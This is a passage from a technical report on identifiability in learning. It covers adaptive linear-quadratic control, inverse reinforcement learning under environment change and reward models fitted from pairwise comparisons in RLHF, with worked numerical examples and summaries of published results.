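Anyone who knows a and b can compute the best gain, K = −abp / (r + b²p), where p is the positive solution of p = q + a²rp / (r + b²p). Without noise, p is the total future cost of a deviation of size 1 under the best control. If the noise has a variance of 1, as in all the scalar examples below, p is also the lowest average cost per step that any controller can achieve.

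Putting u = K × x into the first equation gives x' = (a + bK) × x + noise. While the gain stays fixed, the data depend on a and b only through a + bK, the closed-loop coefficient. Even a million observations, which would estimate that coefficient precisely, could not determine a and b separately. Changing a by Δa and b by Δb has no effect on the data under the gain K whenever Δa + K × Δb = 0.

### One hidden difference that is harmless and one that isn't

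Suppose first that effort carries no penalty, so r = 0. The best gain is then K = −a/b, which cancels the whole deviation in one step. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, use this case to show how ambiguity can be harmless. Small changes to the system that the controller can't detect under this gain multiply a and b by the same factor, so they don't change the best gain. For example, the systems (a, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 2) both produce pure noise under a gain of −1, so the controller can't tell them apart, but that gain is best for both.

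In this version, the controller's observations rule out a wrong estimate of the ratio. If the true system is (1, 1) and the estimate is (2, 1), the controller applies a gain of −2 and predicts that deviations will vanish. But the actual closed-loop coefficient is −1, so each deviation returns with its sign reversed. Every self-confirming estimate therefore gives the right gain.

If deviations and effort both carry a penalty of 1, the best gain for the system (1, 1) is about −0.618. Under that gain, a second system, (1.618, 2), behaves exactly as (1, 1) does.

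| System (a, b) | a + bK at gain −0.618 | Average cost at that gain | Best gain | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.382 | 1.618 | −0.618 | 1.618 |
| (1.618, 2) | 0.382 | 1.618 | −0.698 | 1.564 |

The same input moves the second system twice as far, so it is worth correcting more of each deviation. If the second system is the real one but the controller's estimate is (1, 1), the controller applies −0.618, and both the deviations and the costs match its predictions. Like the shop with its self-confirming price, it gets no evidence of an error, even though its cost is about 3.4 percent higher than necessary at every step.

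The reverse mistake doesn't persist. If the real system is (1, 1) and the estimate is (1.618, 2), the controller applies a gain of −0.698 and predicts a coefficient of 0.223. The actual coefficient is 0.302, so further data will count against the estimate.

There are many other traps. For the true system (1, 1), the estimate (0.8, 0.6) makes −0.5 the best gain, and under that gain both systems have a coefficient of 0.5. The average cost is then 1.667 instead of the optimal 1.618. With these penalties, almost every gain that keeps the system stable is the best gain for some estimate that gives the same coefficient as the true system.

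### Estimates that match only the loop

Control theorists have known about this failure since the 1970s. In 1974, Mandl studied controllers that act on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the candidate that makes the observed data most probable. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recounts his result that the estimate converges to the truth if the candidates meet an "identifiability condition". This condition is so restrictive that even a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts violates it, since playing one gives no information about the other.

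Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied systems whose transition probabilities depend on the controller's action and an unknown parameter. The parameter comes from a finite list of values, each with its own control rule. They proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a value that gives correct predictions under its own rule. That value may give wrong predictions under any other rule, including the best one.

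Kumar (1984), in *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?*, asked whether controllers of this kind reach the best rule for costs in general. Lin, Kumar and Seidman took up the question in 1985 and, according to Vignola and colleagues, argued that certainty equivalence can fail for any criterion other than minimizing the variance of the output, which is the goal when control effort is not penalized.

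Polderman's *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control* (1986) describes the failure geometrically. It defines two sets of models. G contains every estimate that a controller can't refute while acting on it, and H contains every model whose best gain is also best for the true system. A designer would like the estimates to end up in both. For scalar systems, each set is a curve in the plane of a and b. If the true system is (1, 1) and the objective penalizes effort, G passes through (0.8, 0.6), H contains all the pairs with a best gain of −0.618, and the two curves meet only at (1, 1).

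Polderman proved that this holds generally for systems with several variables, provided that effort is penalized and, in discrete time, that the matrix playing the role of a is invertible. Aiming only for the right control rule turns out to be no easier than identifying the whole system, though he had expected it might be, since so many models share that rule. His theorem is about which estimates are safe to settle on, and he doesn't claim that every estimation method will end up in G.

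*On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018) shows that self-confirming estimates have measure zero among all possible estimates, so an estimate drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely not be one. This doesn't rule them out under plain certainty equivalence, because its estimates aren't random draws. They are fitted to data from the controller's own loop, and an estimate becomes self-confirming by fitting that loop.

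### A test for whether ambiguity matters

Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, turns the contrast between the two scalar examples into a general condition. The state and the input may now have several components, so matrices A and B replace a and b. Each matrix is a constant plus a linear function of the unknown parameters. Controller identifiability holds if every parameter change that cannot be detected under the optimal feedback also leaves the optimal gain unchanged.

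In symbols, let v be a direction in which the parameters could change, and let ΔA and ΔB be the resulting changes in the matrices. Write Z(v) = ΔA + ΔB × K for the change in the closed loop with the gain held fixed, and DK(v) for the rate at which the optimal gain changes in that direction. The condition is

ker Z ⊆ ker DK,

where the kernel, ker, of a map is the set of directions that it sends to zero. Thus Z(v) = 0 must imply DK(v) = 0. The condition mentions only rates of change, but Liu proves that when it holds, every sufficiently small invisible change leaves the optimal gain exactly as it was.

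For a scalar system with both coefficients unknown, the test depends only on how fast the best gain changes along the invisible direction. This rate is −p(a + bK) / (r + b²p) per unit of b. When a = b = 1 and both penalties are 1, it is about −0.236 rather than zero, so the condition fails. The rate is zero only if the closed-loop coefficient a + bK is zero. Under the best control, that coefficient is ar / (r + b²p), so the ambiguity is harmless if control effort is not penalized (r = 0) or if a = 0.

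Under the second possibility, the system has no memory. Deviations don't persist, so there is nothing to correct and the best input is zero, whatever the value of b. Liu gives an example that combines such a channel with an ordinary one. A good controller never uses the input in the memoryless channel, so the data contain no information about that input's strength, and none is needed for good control.

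Cases like this are the exception when all effort is penalized. Liu shows that if A is invertible, controller identifiability requires the data to reveal every unknown parameter that affects the dynamics, which agrees with Polderman's result. Prior knowledge can make that possible. If the designer already knows b, the invisible direction disappears, because any change in a shows up in the loop. If the designer knows a, changes in b show up as long as the best gain isn't zero. The seller who knew one of the two numbers in the demand line was in a similar position.

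Vignola and colleagues restate the test in terms of cost. They call a direction harmless if small errors along it do not increase the cost to second order. This definition agrees with Liu's when the effort penalty is positive, and it also covers inputs with no effort penalty.

### How fast regret grows

Liu's main theorem ties the test to the lowest worst-case regret that any controller can guarantee over T steps.

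| Condition at a known starting model | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| No small parameter change affects the optimal gain to first order | Bounded |
| Some changes affect it, but no invisible one does | Order log T |
| An invisible change affects it | Order √T |

The theorem is local, meaning that the controller starts with a known model and the true parameters lie within a constant times T^(−1/4) of it, where T is the number of steps. With a constant of 1, that distance is 0.1 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.01 for a run of 100 million. Liu chooses this distance because a controller that learns nothing and keeps its starting gain then has regret of order √T at most. Its gain is wrong by about T^(−1/4), and each of the T steps adds about the square of that error to the regret. In the third row of the table, therefore, no learning method improves on the order of regret achieved without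 learning.

The two systems in the example with unit penalties show where √T comes from. For a given deviation x and input u, their predictions of the next deviation differ by u + 0.618x, which is also how far the input departs from the first system's best rule. If the first system is the real one, the expected loss and the evidence that distinguishes the two systems are both proportional to the square of this difference. The seller near the best price faced the same trade-off, since each unit of evidence cost a fixed amount of revenue.

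When the condition holds, Liu's controller uses certainty equivalence but estimates only the visible part of the parameters. It updates the gain only at the end of each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. In simulations of up to 16,384 steps, the error in the full parameter list levelled off at the size of the invisible part, while the error in the gain kept falling.

Leaving out the invisible part can sometimes increase the loss, however. In one of Liu's examples, the invisible part has no effect on the optimal gain if the visible part equals its starting value. If the visible part is off by μ and the invisible part by ν, ignoring ν shifts the gain by about μν/4. When both are off by 0.1, the shift is only about 0.0025, and the resulting loss stays bounded over the run. Liu's general upper bound has a term that grows in proportion to T if the neighbourhood doesn't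 shrink as the run gets longer.

Vignola and colleagues' controller starts with a gain that keeps the system stable, rough bounds on the system's parameters and a known horizon of T steps, but it doesn't need a nearly correct model. It adds noise to its inputs for a warm-up of order log T steps, then applies certainty equivalence without further exploration. If an estimate looks unusable or the deviations grow too large, it returns permanently to its starting gain. For any fixed system where controller identifiability holds, its expected regret is at most a constant times (log T)². Over a million steps, (log T)² is about 191 and √T is 1,000. Chance variation in a single run is of order √T even for the optimal controller, so the guarantee applies only to the average over many runs.

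The constant can be huge close to a system that fails the test. Their example has two state variables, and the unknown parameter θ lies between −0.05 and 0.05:

x1' = x2/4 + θ × u + noise,
x2' = u + noise.

At θ = 0, an input can't reduce the first deviation and only disturbs the second, so the best input is zero and the data contain no information about θ. For any other θ the test succeeds, but small positive and small negative values require weak inputs in opposite directions, and weak inputs produce little evidence about the sign of θ. Vignola and colleagues prove that no controller can guarantee regret below order √T over this whole family, even when control effort isn't penalized. The result also holds if θ = 0 is excluded.

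The bound's growth rate matters more than its size. When effort is not penalized, the bound is 0.00036 × √T − 2.4, which is negative until T passes about 44 million. It still shows that passing the test at the true system doesn't ensure fast learning across all the systems a designer considers possible. The designer usually can't run the test in advance either, because it depends on the true system, which is unknown.

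Vignola and colleagues show that, when control effort is not penalized, knowing in advance the directions in which inputs can move the state is enough for logarithmic regret, even without knowing how strongly they move it. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the pole's length determines the ratio between the input's effects on the cart's speed and on the pole's rotation. Measuring the pole therefore gives the ratio, even if the force produced by a given command is unknown. Over 700,000 steps, a learner given this ratio had regret consistent with the logarithmic bound, while the regret of a learner without it grew visibly faster.

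### Wobbling the input and betting on the better system

A controller that can't rely on controller identifiability has to generate informative data deliberately. The simplest way is to add a small random amount e to the input, so that u = K × x + e. The next deviation is then (a + bK) × x + b × e + noise, so the controller can estimate b from how the next deviation varies with e. It can then subtract bK from the closed-loop coefficient, a + bK, to get a.

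Suppose the true system is (1.618, 2), the estimate is (1, 1), and the added noise has variance 0.1/√t at step t. Over 10,000 steps, the noise adds about 145 to the control cost, while keeping the wrong gain throughout would add 537. By then the noise has shifted the log-odds between the two systems by about 10 on average, which turns even odds into roughly 22,000 to 1. The controller could stop adding noise much earlier if these were the only two candidates, but with a continuous range it has to continue because there are always closer candidates to rule out. According to Vignola and colleagues, Mania and co-authors proved in 2019 that certainty equivalence with added input noise has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that no method does better in the worst case when the system is fully unknown.

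Faradonbeh and colleagues study a controller that adds random noise to its estimate of the system instead of to the input. It uses each perturbed estimate for a period, and the periods lengthen over time. The perturbations shrink roughly as t^(−1/4), like the forced deviations of the seller's price. They prove that regret is at most of order √T × log T, and prove a slightly weaker bound for posterior sampling.

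Cost-biased estimation instead uses the fact that certainty equivalence errs in a known direction. Campi and Kumar (1998) explain why in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*. If an estimate matches the true system under the gain it recommends, then running the true system with that gain costs exactly what the estimate predicts. The predicted cost is the minimum for the estimated system. The true system's minimum may be lower, but it can't be higher, because this gain already achieves the predicted cost. Self-confirming estimates therefore never underestimate the true system's minimum cost. Likewise, in the example, only the costlier of the two systems could trap the controller.

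The remedy is to favour systems with lower costs. Campi and Kumar add a term to the least-squares criterion, so that at time t the controller picks the A and B that minimise

sum of squared prediction errors + μ(t) × J(A, B),

where J(A, B) is the lowest average cost possible for that system. The weight μ(t) must grow without limit, so that it eventually outweighs any lucky advantage the costlier system has gained in the data. But it must grow more slowly than log t, or it would overrule real evidence about the loop.

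Suppose the only candidates are (1, 1) and (1.618, 2), whose lowest costs differ by about 0.054. If (1.618, 2) is the true system, both fit equally well under the gain −0.618, so the added term eventually makes the controller choose the right one and move to −0.698. If (1, 1) is the true system, the added term sometimes makes the controller try −0.698 by mistake. At that gain, the wrong system adds about 0.007 more squared error per step than the right one. The mistake therefore lasts about 8 steps for each unit of the weight μ, or about 39 steps in total by the time μ reaches 5.

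Kumar and Becker introduced this idea in 1982 for systems that jump between states. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes their version, which multiplies the likelihood of each candidate by a growing power of the best reward it allows. Proofs for linear systems at first covered only a finite list of candidates, where a wrong candidate can gain a limited advantage by chance. Campi and Kumar extended the proofs to a continuous range of candidates, except for a measure-zero set of true systems. They showed that the average cost converges to the lowest possible value, but gave no rate for the regret. Later controllers based on the same optimism achieved regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

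The problem has reappeared in reinforcement learning with neural networks. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes how an agent that plans with its most likely model can settle on a model and a policy that are consistent with each other but suboptimal in the real environment.

### What carries over to unknown rewards

None of these papers extends the test to unknown rewards, so the comparison is this report's own reading. The same basic logic applies to rewards. The first step is to find which differences between the candidates don't show in the data, and the second is to check whether any of them changes the best action. A learner can leave a difference unresolved if it doesn't change the best action, as Liu's controller does with the invisible parameters.

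The remedies carry over less well. In the regulator, a and b are confounded only while the gain stays fixed, and adding a little noise to the input separates them. But no change to the tea drinker's options would reveal the overall level of their rewards. Input noise can help only with differences that some available action would expose.

Cost-biased estimation also depends on a known cost formula. Its optimistic guesses are predictions about the machine, so the machine's behaviour contradicts them if they are wrong. A learner that favoured the reward function with the highest achievable return could always prefer one with 100 added to every outcome, and no choice data would contradict the inflated rewards.

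The regret rates also rely on the problem being smooth. The best gain shifts gradually with the parameters, and a small error in the gain adds regret proportional to the square of the error. A choice among a few separate actions can instead change abruptly. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, gradually scaling up one candidate reward switched the mean-reward policy straight from C to B. A test limited to tiny changes around one candidate could miss that switch, so when rewards are unknown, the comparison has to cover the whole feasible set.

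## Learning from demonstrations and acting in a changed environment

The controller knew its goal and had to learn how its machine responds, whereas a learner that watches demonstrations usually knows how the environment responds to each action and has to work out what the expert wants. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it goes from behaviour to a reward, the reverse of reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question back to 1964, when Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, like the regulator's, from the optimal policy.

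If the learner will only work where the expert did, it can copy the expert and ignore the reward. It needs the reward when the environment changes, for example when a robot moves from a simulator to a real workshop. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a pattern fitted to their past behaviour stops predicting what they do. What people want is more likely to stay the same. But rewards that lead to the same actions in the old environment can lead to opposite actions in the new one.

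### What demonstrations cannot reveal

A constant reward is the simplest one that fits any optimal expert, because it makes every action optimal. When Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000, they described all the rewards that depend only on the state and make an observed policy optimal. They then selected one under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This avoids the constant reward only by convention, since the demonstrations fit a constant just as well.

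In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell had described a less obvious change to the reward, potential shaping. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward for each move from s to s' with

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γ × Φ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that only the kitchen of a house has a potential, of 100. A robot that enters the kitchen receives an extra 90. When it leaves one step later it loses 100, which is worth 90 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. (If it stays forever, it loses 10 per step, which also adds up to 90.) Over any route, the extra terms sum to minus the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change. The optimal policies are therefore the same under r and r', and this holds in every environment.

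It holds only if the learner discounts the future as the expert does. At a discount factor of 0.8, the robot still gains 90 on entering the kitchen, but the later loss is worth only 80, so routes through the kitchen look 10 better than they are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) explains the problem with a similar example and proves that even a slightly different discount factor removes any guarantee about the inferred reward, because the demonstrations put no limit on the size of the potential.

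A perfect expert shows only which action is best in each state. Much of the theory assumes a noisier expert, who earns a bonus for unpredictability (measured by entropy) and so takes every action sometimes, but better actions more often. This expert takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then continuing optimally, V(s) is the value of being in s, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The probabilities reveal by how much one action beats another, but not whether the advantage comes from the action itself or from where it leads. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the same behaviour and has v as its value function:

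r(s, a) = λ × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state).

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The expert's probabilities must sum to 1 in each state, so they provide only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of v, one for each state.

If we set v to zero everywhere, the reward is λ × log π(a|s), so actions the expert takes more often have higher rewards. If λ is 1 and the expert goes right 73 percent of the time and left otherwise, the reward is −0.31 for going right and −1.31 for going left, wherever those actions lead. An expert with this reward has no goal beyond the next step. Cao and colleagues argue that many existing methods implicitly assume such an expert.

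The formula resembles potential shaping with −v as the potential, except that its last term is an average over the states each action led to in the expert's environment. Under potential shaping, the extra reward depends on the state the robot actually reaches, so the shaping terms still cancel if its actions lead elsewhere in a new environment. If a learner instead gives each action a fixed reward based on the expert's average, the terms are sure to cancel only in the expert's environment.

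### Comparing the ambiguity with the intended use

Skalse and colleagues propose a general way to decide whether such differences matter. Let f(r) be the data that an expert with reward r would generate, given unlimited observation, and let g(r) be whatever we want to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in some environment. The data are sufficient for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

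f(r1) = f(r2) implies g(r1) = g(r2).

A certainty-equivalent learner can then safely use any reward that fits the data. The same comparison ranks data sources by how much ambiguity they leave. If each of two sources resolves some ambiguity that the other does not, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

Skalse's thesis shows that if the learner stays in the expert's environment, all the rewards that fit a noisy expert of this kind rank every policy in the same order as the true reward. A perfect expert's behaviour determines which policies are best, but generally not how the others rank, which could matter if a new rule forbids the best policy and the learner needs the second best. Both results assume that the learner has the right model of how the expert chooses, which is doubtful when the expert is a person.

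In a new environment, g refers to different dynamics, and the data may no longer be sufficient. For example, if a locked door kept the expert out of a room, the demonstrations do not constrain the reward in that room, and the learner may now have to enter it. Ambiguity about the reward can also cause harm when the new environment has the same rooms and actions.

### When the controls are reversed

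A robot stands at a junction and can press a button marked "left" or one marked "right". The goal is on the right. The true reward gives 1 for reaching the goal, and a rival reward gives 1 for pressing "right". Later, a technician reverses the controls, so pressing "right" moves the robot left.

| Environment | Button pressed | Goal reward | Button reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | 1 | 1 |
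| Original | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | Left | 1 | 0 |

In the original environment, a noisy expert with λ = 1 presses "right" about 73 percent of the time under both rewards, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless there, because a certainty-equivalent learner presses "right" whichever reward it picks. If it picked the button reward, it keeps pressing "right" after the reversal and receives a true reward of 0, the lowest possible.

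The robot can't correct its error in the new environment because it never observes the true reward. The shop could count its revenue, so a test price would have exposed its mistake. The robot can see that "right" now leads away from the goal, but that is consistent with both candidate rewards, and under its estimate it still earns 1 per press. Trying the other button wouldn't help it determine which reward is true.

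The demonstrations don't help a mean-reward policy either, because they leave its starting probabilities unchanged. If the robot gives the button reward a probability of 0.6, it values "right" at 0.6 and "left" at 0.4, and presses "right". An adaptive policy would instead seek evidence from the expert. In one demonstration with the reversed controls, the expert would press "left" with probability 0.73 under the goal reward and 0.27 under the button reward. Copying that demonstration would raise the robot's chance of pressing the correct button from 0.6 to 0.73, so the demonstration is worth up to 0.13 for one press, and more if the robot will face the junction many times.

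### How small a change can do harm

A much smaller change than a full reversal can also mislead the learner. Suppose a reward pays α for pressing "right" and β for reaching the goal, which is on the right. Each press moves the robot in the chosen direction with probability q and in the opposite direction otherwise. Pressing "right" then beats pressing "left" by α + (2q − 1) × β. In the original environment q is 1, so the demonstrations reveal only that α + β = 1. The true reward has α = 0 and β = 1, but α = −9 and β = 10 fits equally well. If q drops to 0.9, "right" is still better by 0.8 under the true reward, but worse by 1 under the alternative. A learner that picked the alternative therefore presses "left".

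Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, then for any values we choose for the actions whose consequences differ in the new environment, some reward assigns those values and still fits the demonstrations perfectly. Skalse's thesis illustrates this with a robot on a grid whose controls slip. The command "right" moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right, and 3 and 1 for the diagonal moves. Both average 1 while the controls slip, but once the controls work perfectly, the first gives 1 for the command "right" and the second gives −1.

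Some of these results depend on allowing rewards of any size. Suppose we know that α and β both lie between −1 and 1. Since they sum to 1, neither can be negative, and "right" is better by at least 2q − 1 under every reward that fits. Any slip rate below one half is then harmless, including one press in ten. Full reversal remains dangerous, because both original candidates lie within these limits. A learner can therefore tolerate small changes if it has a reason to rule out extreme rewards, but the demonstrations don't provide one.

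### Choosing for the worst case

Skalse and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it is often hard to apply and doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. They represent the intended use as a set of options x and a loss L(r, x) from choosing x when r is the true reward.

Most existing methods, they point out, take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. They propose the minimax choice instead, which is the option whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the intended use:

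uninformativeness = min over x of (max over feasible r of L(r, x)).

Suppose the robot presses "left" with probability x at the junction with reversed controls, and let the loss be the regret. Its expected loss is 1 − x if the goal reward is true and x if the button reward is true. The minimax choice is to toss a fair coin, which gives an expected loss of 0.5 in either case. With the original controls, the robot can press "right" and lose nothing. The same demonstrations therefore have an uninformativeness of 0 with the original controls and 0.5 with the reversed controls.

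Lazzati and Metelli's experiment applies the idea to a different task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. A simulated person, Alice, travels along a three-lane road and values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values. It must use one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual trips to estimate how much better it is for Alice to keep steering right than left. The true difference is 0.39.

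Across the feasible set, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. For this kind of loss, the minimax choice is the midpoint, 0.2, and the uninformativeness is half the width of the range, 0.82. The actual error was 0.19. A learner that used an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64, if it picked one end of the range and the truth was at the other. But the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers. The experiment is a small illustration that uses exact policies and dynamics, and the learner estimates a number but doesn't have to act on it. A version for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, adds simulations of how the algorithm behaves.

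Choosing for the worst case can be far too cautious when some candidate rewards are implausible. Hardly anyone wants a robot to press a particular button for its own sake. If we give the goal reward a probability of 99 percent, pressing "left" after the reversal has an expected loss of 0.01, while tossing a coin has an expected loss of 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli respond that they assume only that the true reward is in the feasible set and don't assign probabilities to rewards. A learner with no other information has no grounds for treating the button reward as unlikely.

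However, the minimax choice also relies on assumptions that the data don't support. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli note that worst-case methods must restrict the feasible set to rewards of limited size, since otherwise the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy. They add that it is unclear what bias the choice of limits introduces. If the button reward at the junction may pay 10 instead of 1, the robot loses 1 − x under the goal reward and 10x under the button reward, so the minimax choice is to press "left" only one time in eleven. The higher limit biases the robot towards the less plausible candidate because the possible loss under that candidate is larger. With a probability of 99 percent on the goal reward, the mean-reward policy would still press "left", which has an expected reward of 0.99, against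 0.1 for "right".

It is also hard to choose a neutral prior. Suppose one door leads to a single room, another leads to a choice of three, and all four rooms are equally far away. If we draw each room's value independently from the same uniform distribution, the best room is behind the second door three times out of four. Before seeing any expert act, a learner with this prior therefore expects most experts to choose the second door. *Generalizing Behavior* shows that the most common uniform prior over rewards has a bias of this kind, and proposes priors that treat every policy the expert might demonstrate as equally likely, though these are still not neutral about what people want.

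The objection therefore holds where there is real evidence about which rewards people have. A learner with such evidence should use it, either as probabilities or to remove candidates from the feasible set. Without such evidence, a confident prior only hides the ambiguity. Even a learner that acts on the average reward can use the uninformativeness as a warning. An uninformativeness of 0.5 at the junction, where the learner can lose at most 1, is a good reason to get another demonstration before acting. Pessimistic methods for learning from comparisons use similar caution.

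### Watching the expert in a second environment

Demonstrations in a different environment can remove ambiguity that even a million in the original one would not. With the original controls, the robot learned that α + β = 1. If it then sees the expert press "left" 73 percent of the time with the reversed controls, it learns that α − β = −1, so α = 0 and β = 1. This works only if the expert knows about the reversal. An expert who doesn't might press "right" by mistake, which would seem to confirm the button reward.

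Cao and colleagues prove that an expert's policies in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, as do its policies under two different discount factors in one environment. The kind of change that can mislead a learner at deployment can therefore help it identify the reward while the expert is still available. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reviews the other work on this approach. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) showed that a learner can identify the reward by choosing the tasks itself, if it sees the expert's full policy in each. They also bounded the number of mistakes a learner makes when an adversary chooses the tasks. Rolland and colleagues (2022) studied learning from several experts and also found that sufficiently varied environments reveal the reward up to a constant.

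With a limited number of demonstrations, the robot's estimate of β is more precise when the environments differ more. Suppose the robot sees 1,000 demonstrations with the original controls and 1,000 with controls that slip once in ten presses. It can estimate α + 0.8β from the second set. In principle this is enough to find β, but the quantities estimated from the two sets differ by only 0.2β, so a small error in either causes a large error in the estimate of β. The standard error of β is about 0.49, too large to be much use when the true value is 1. If the second set comes from the reversed controls instead, the standard error is about 0.05. The robot would need nearly 100 times as many demonstrations with the original and slipping controls to match that.

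Each setting of the controls reveals the reward along one direction in the plane of α and β. The directions for the original and slipping controls are only about 6 degrees apart, while those for the original and reversed controls are at right angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) used angles of this sort to give conditions for transfer. Villin and colleagues summarise the result as saying that a reward learned in one environment transfers to another only if the parts of the reward that the two environments can identify overlap enough. A similar environment therefore adds little information about the reward, but a reward learned without it transfers to it well. For example, the robot learns little more from demonstrations with slipping controls, and a bounded reward learned without them still works well when the controls slip.

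*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner with only one source environment and one known target. Villin and colleagues report a guarantee of good transfer from a finite number of demonstrations, provided that the source data cover the situations that arise in the target. This is again a coverage condition, and a learner with a fixed set of demonstrations can do little if it fails.

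Villin and colleagues study a learner that can choose where the expert demonstrates, from a fixed list of environments. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner knows how noisy the expert is. The learner calculates how much any change in the weights would alter the expert's policy in each environment. If the policy would stay the same, demonstrations in that environment can't reveal the change. The learner first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the weights. After that, it always asks for a demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most about the weights it is still unsure of.

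They prove that after the first phase, the largest loss in any environment on the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. For an environment outside the list, the bound includes an extra term for parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't shrink this term. If the learner is wrong about the expert's noise, the guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour.

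In one set of simulations, each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a list of ten randomly generated environments. These environments either differed from one another by similar amounts or included some that were much more isolated than others. Villin and colleagues then measured each learner's largest loss over 1,000 environments it had never seen.

| Method | Largest loss × 100, similar differences | Largest loss × 100, uneven differences |
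|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The learner that inferred a reward from a single environment did worse than one that copied the expert's behaviour in that environment. It had picked one of many rewards that fitted the demonstrations, then planned with it in environments where the differences between those rewards mattered. It needed demonstrations from several environments before it transferred better than copying, although better transfer was the expected advantage of inferring a reward.

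Choosing environments actively made little difference when they all differed by similar amounts, because cycling through them was nearly as informative. It helped more with the uneven list. Active choice without the initial cycling gave the best results, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the proof requires that phase. All of these environments were small enough for the researchers to compute the optimal policies exactly.

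They also tested the learners on 100 mazes, in which the expert wanted to reach and stay at one of three goals. Active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. A noisy expert that only cares about the goals moves at random in such a maze, which shows that it equally values all the squares it can reach. An expert that liked going right for its own sake would still favour that direction.

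## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

People who can't demonstrate a task or write a good answer to a question can often still tell which of two attempts is better. Developers of language models rely on this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices so that it can score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey the method from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

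If people make all the comparisons before the learner acts, an adaptive policy has no advantage, because the learner can't request more. The learner can act on the reward that fits best, average over the rewards that fit, or choose cautiously among them.

### Fitting a reward to choices

The usual way to fit a reward is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. If 73 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the gap d between the two rewards should maximise

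73 × log σ(d) + 27 × log σ(−d),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A. The maximum lies where σ(d) equals the observed share of 0.73, so d is about 1. If all 100 people prefer A, a larger gap always fits better, and the modeller has to set a limit on the size of the rewards. The same happens after a single comparison, whichever way it goes.

A reward model can't store a separate score for every possible answer, so it computes scores from features that a language model derives from the prompt and the answer (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA). In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of these features. Fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can identify the weights only through their effect on such differences.

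### Which missing offsets matter

Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt can't be detected from comparisons between those answers, and it doesn't change which one is best. Adding a different constant for each prompt is also harmless if the system has no influence over which prompts it gets, because every policy's average reward then changes by the same amount.

The offset matters if the system uses the scores for anything besides comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose it passes a question to a human whenever its best answer scores below 2. Which questions the human sees then depends on the arbitrary offset. In a long conversation, the system's answers also affect what the user asks next, so a high offset on one prompt can lead the system to steer the user towards it.

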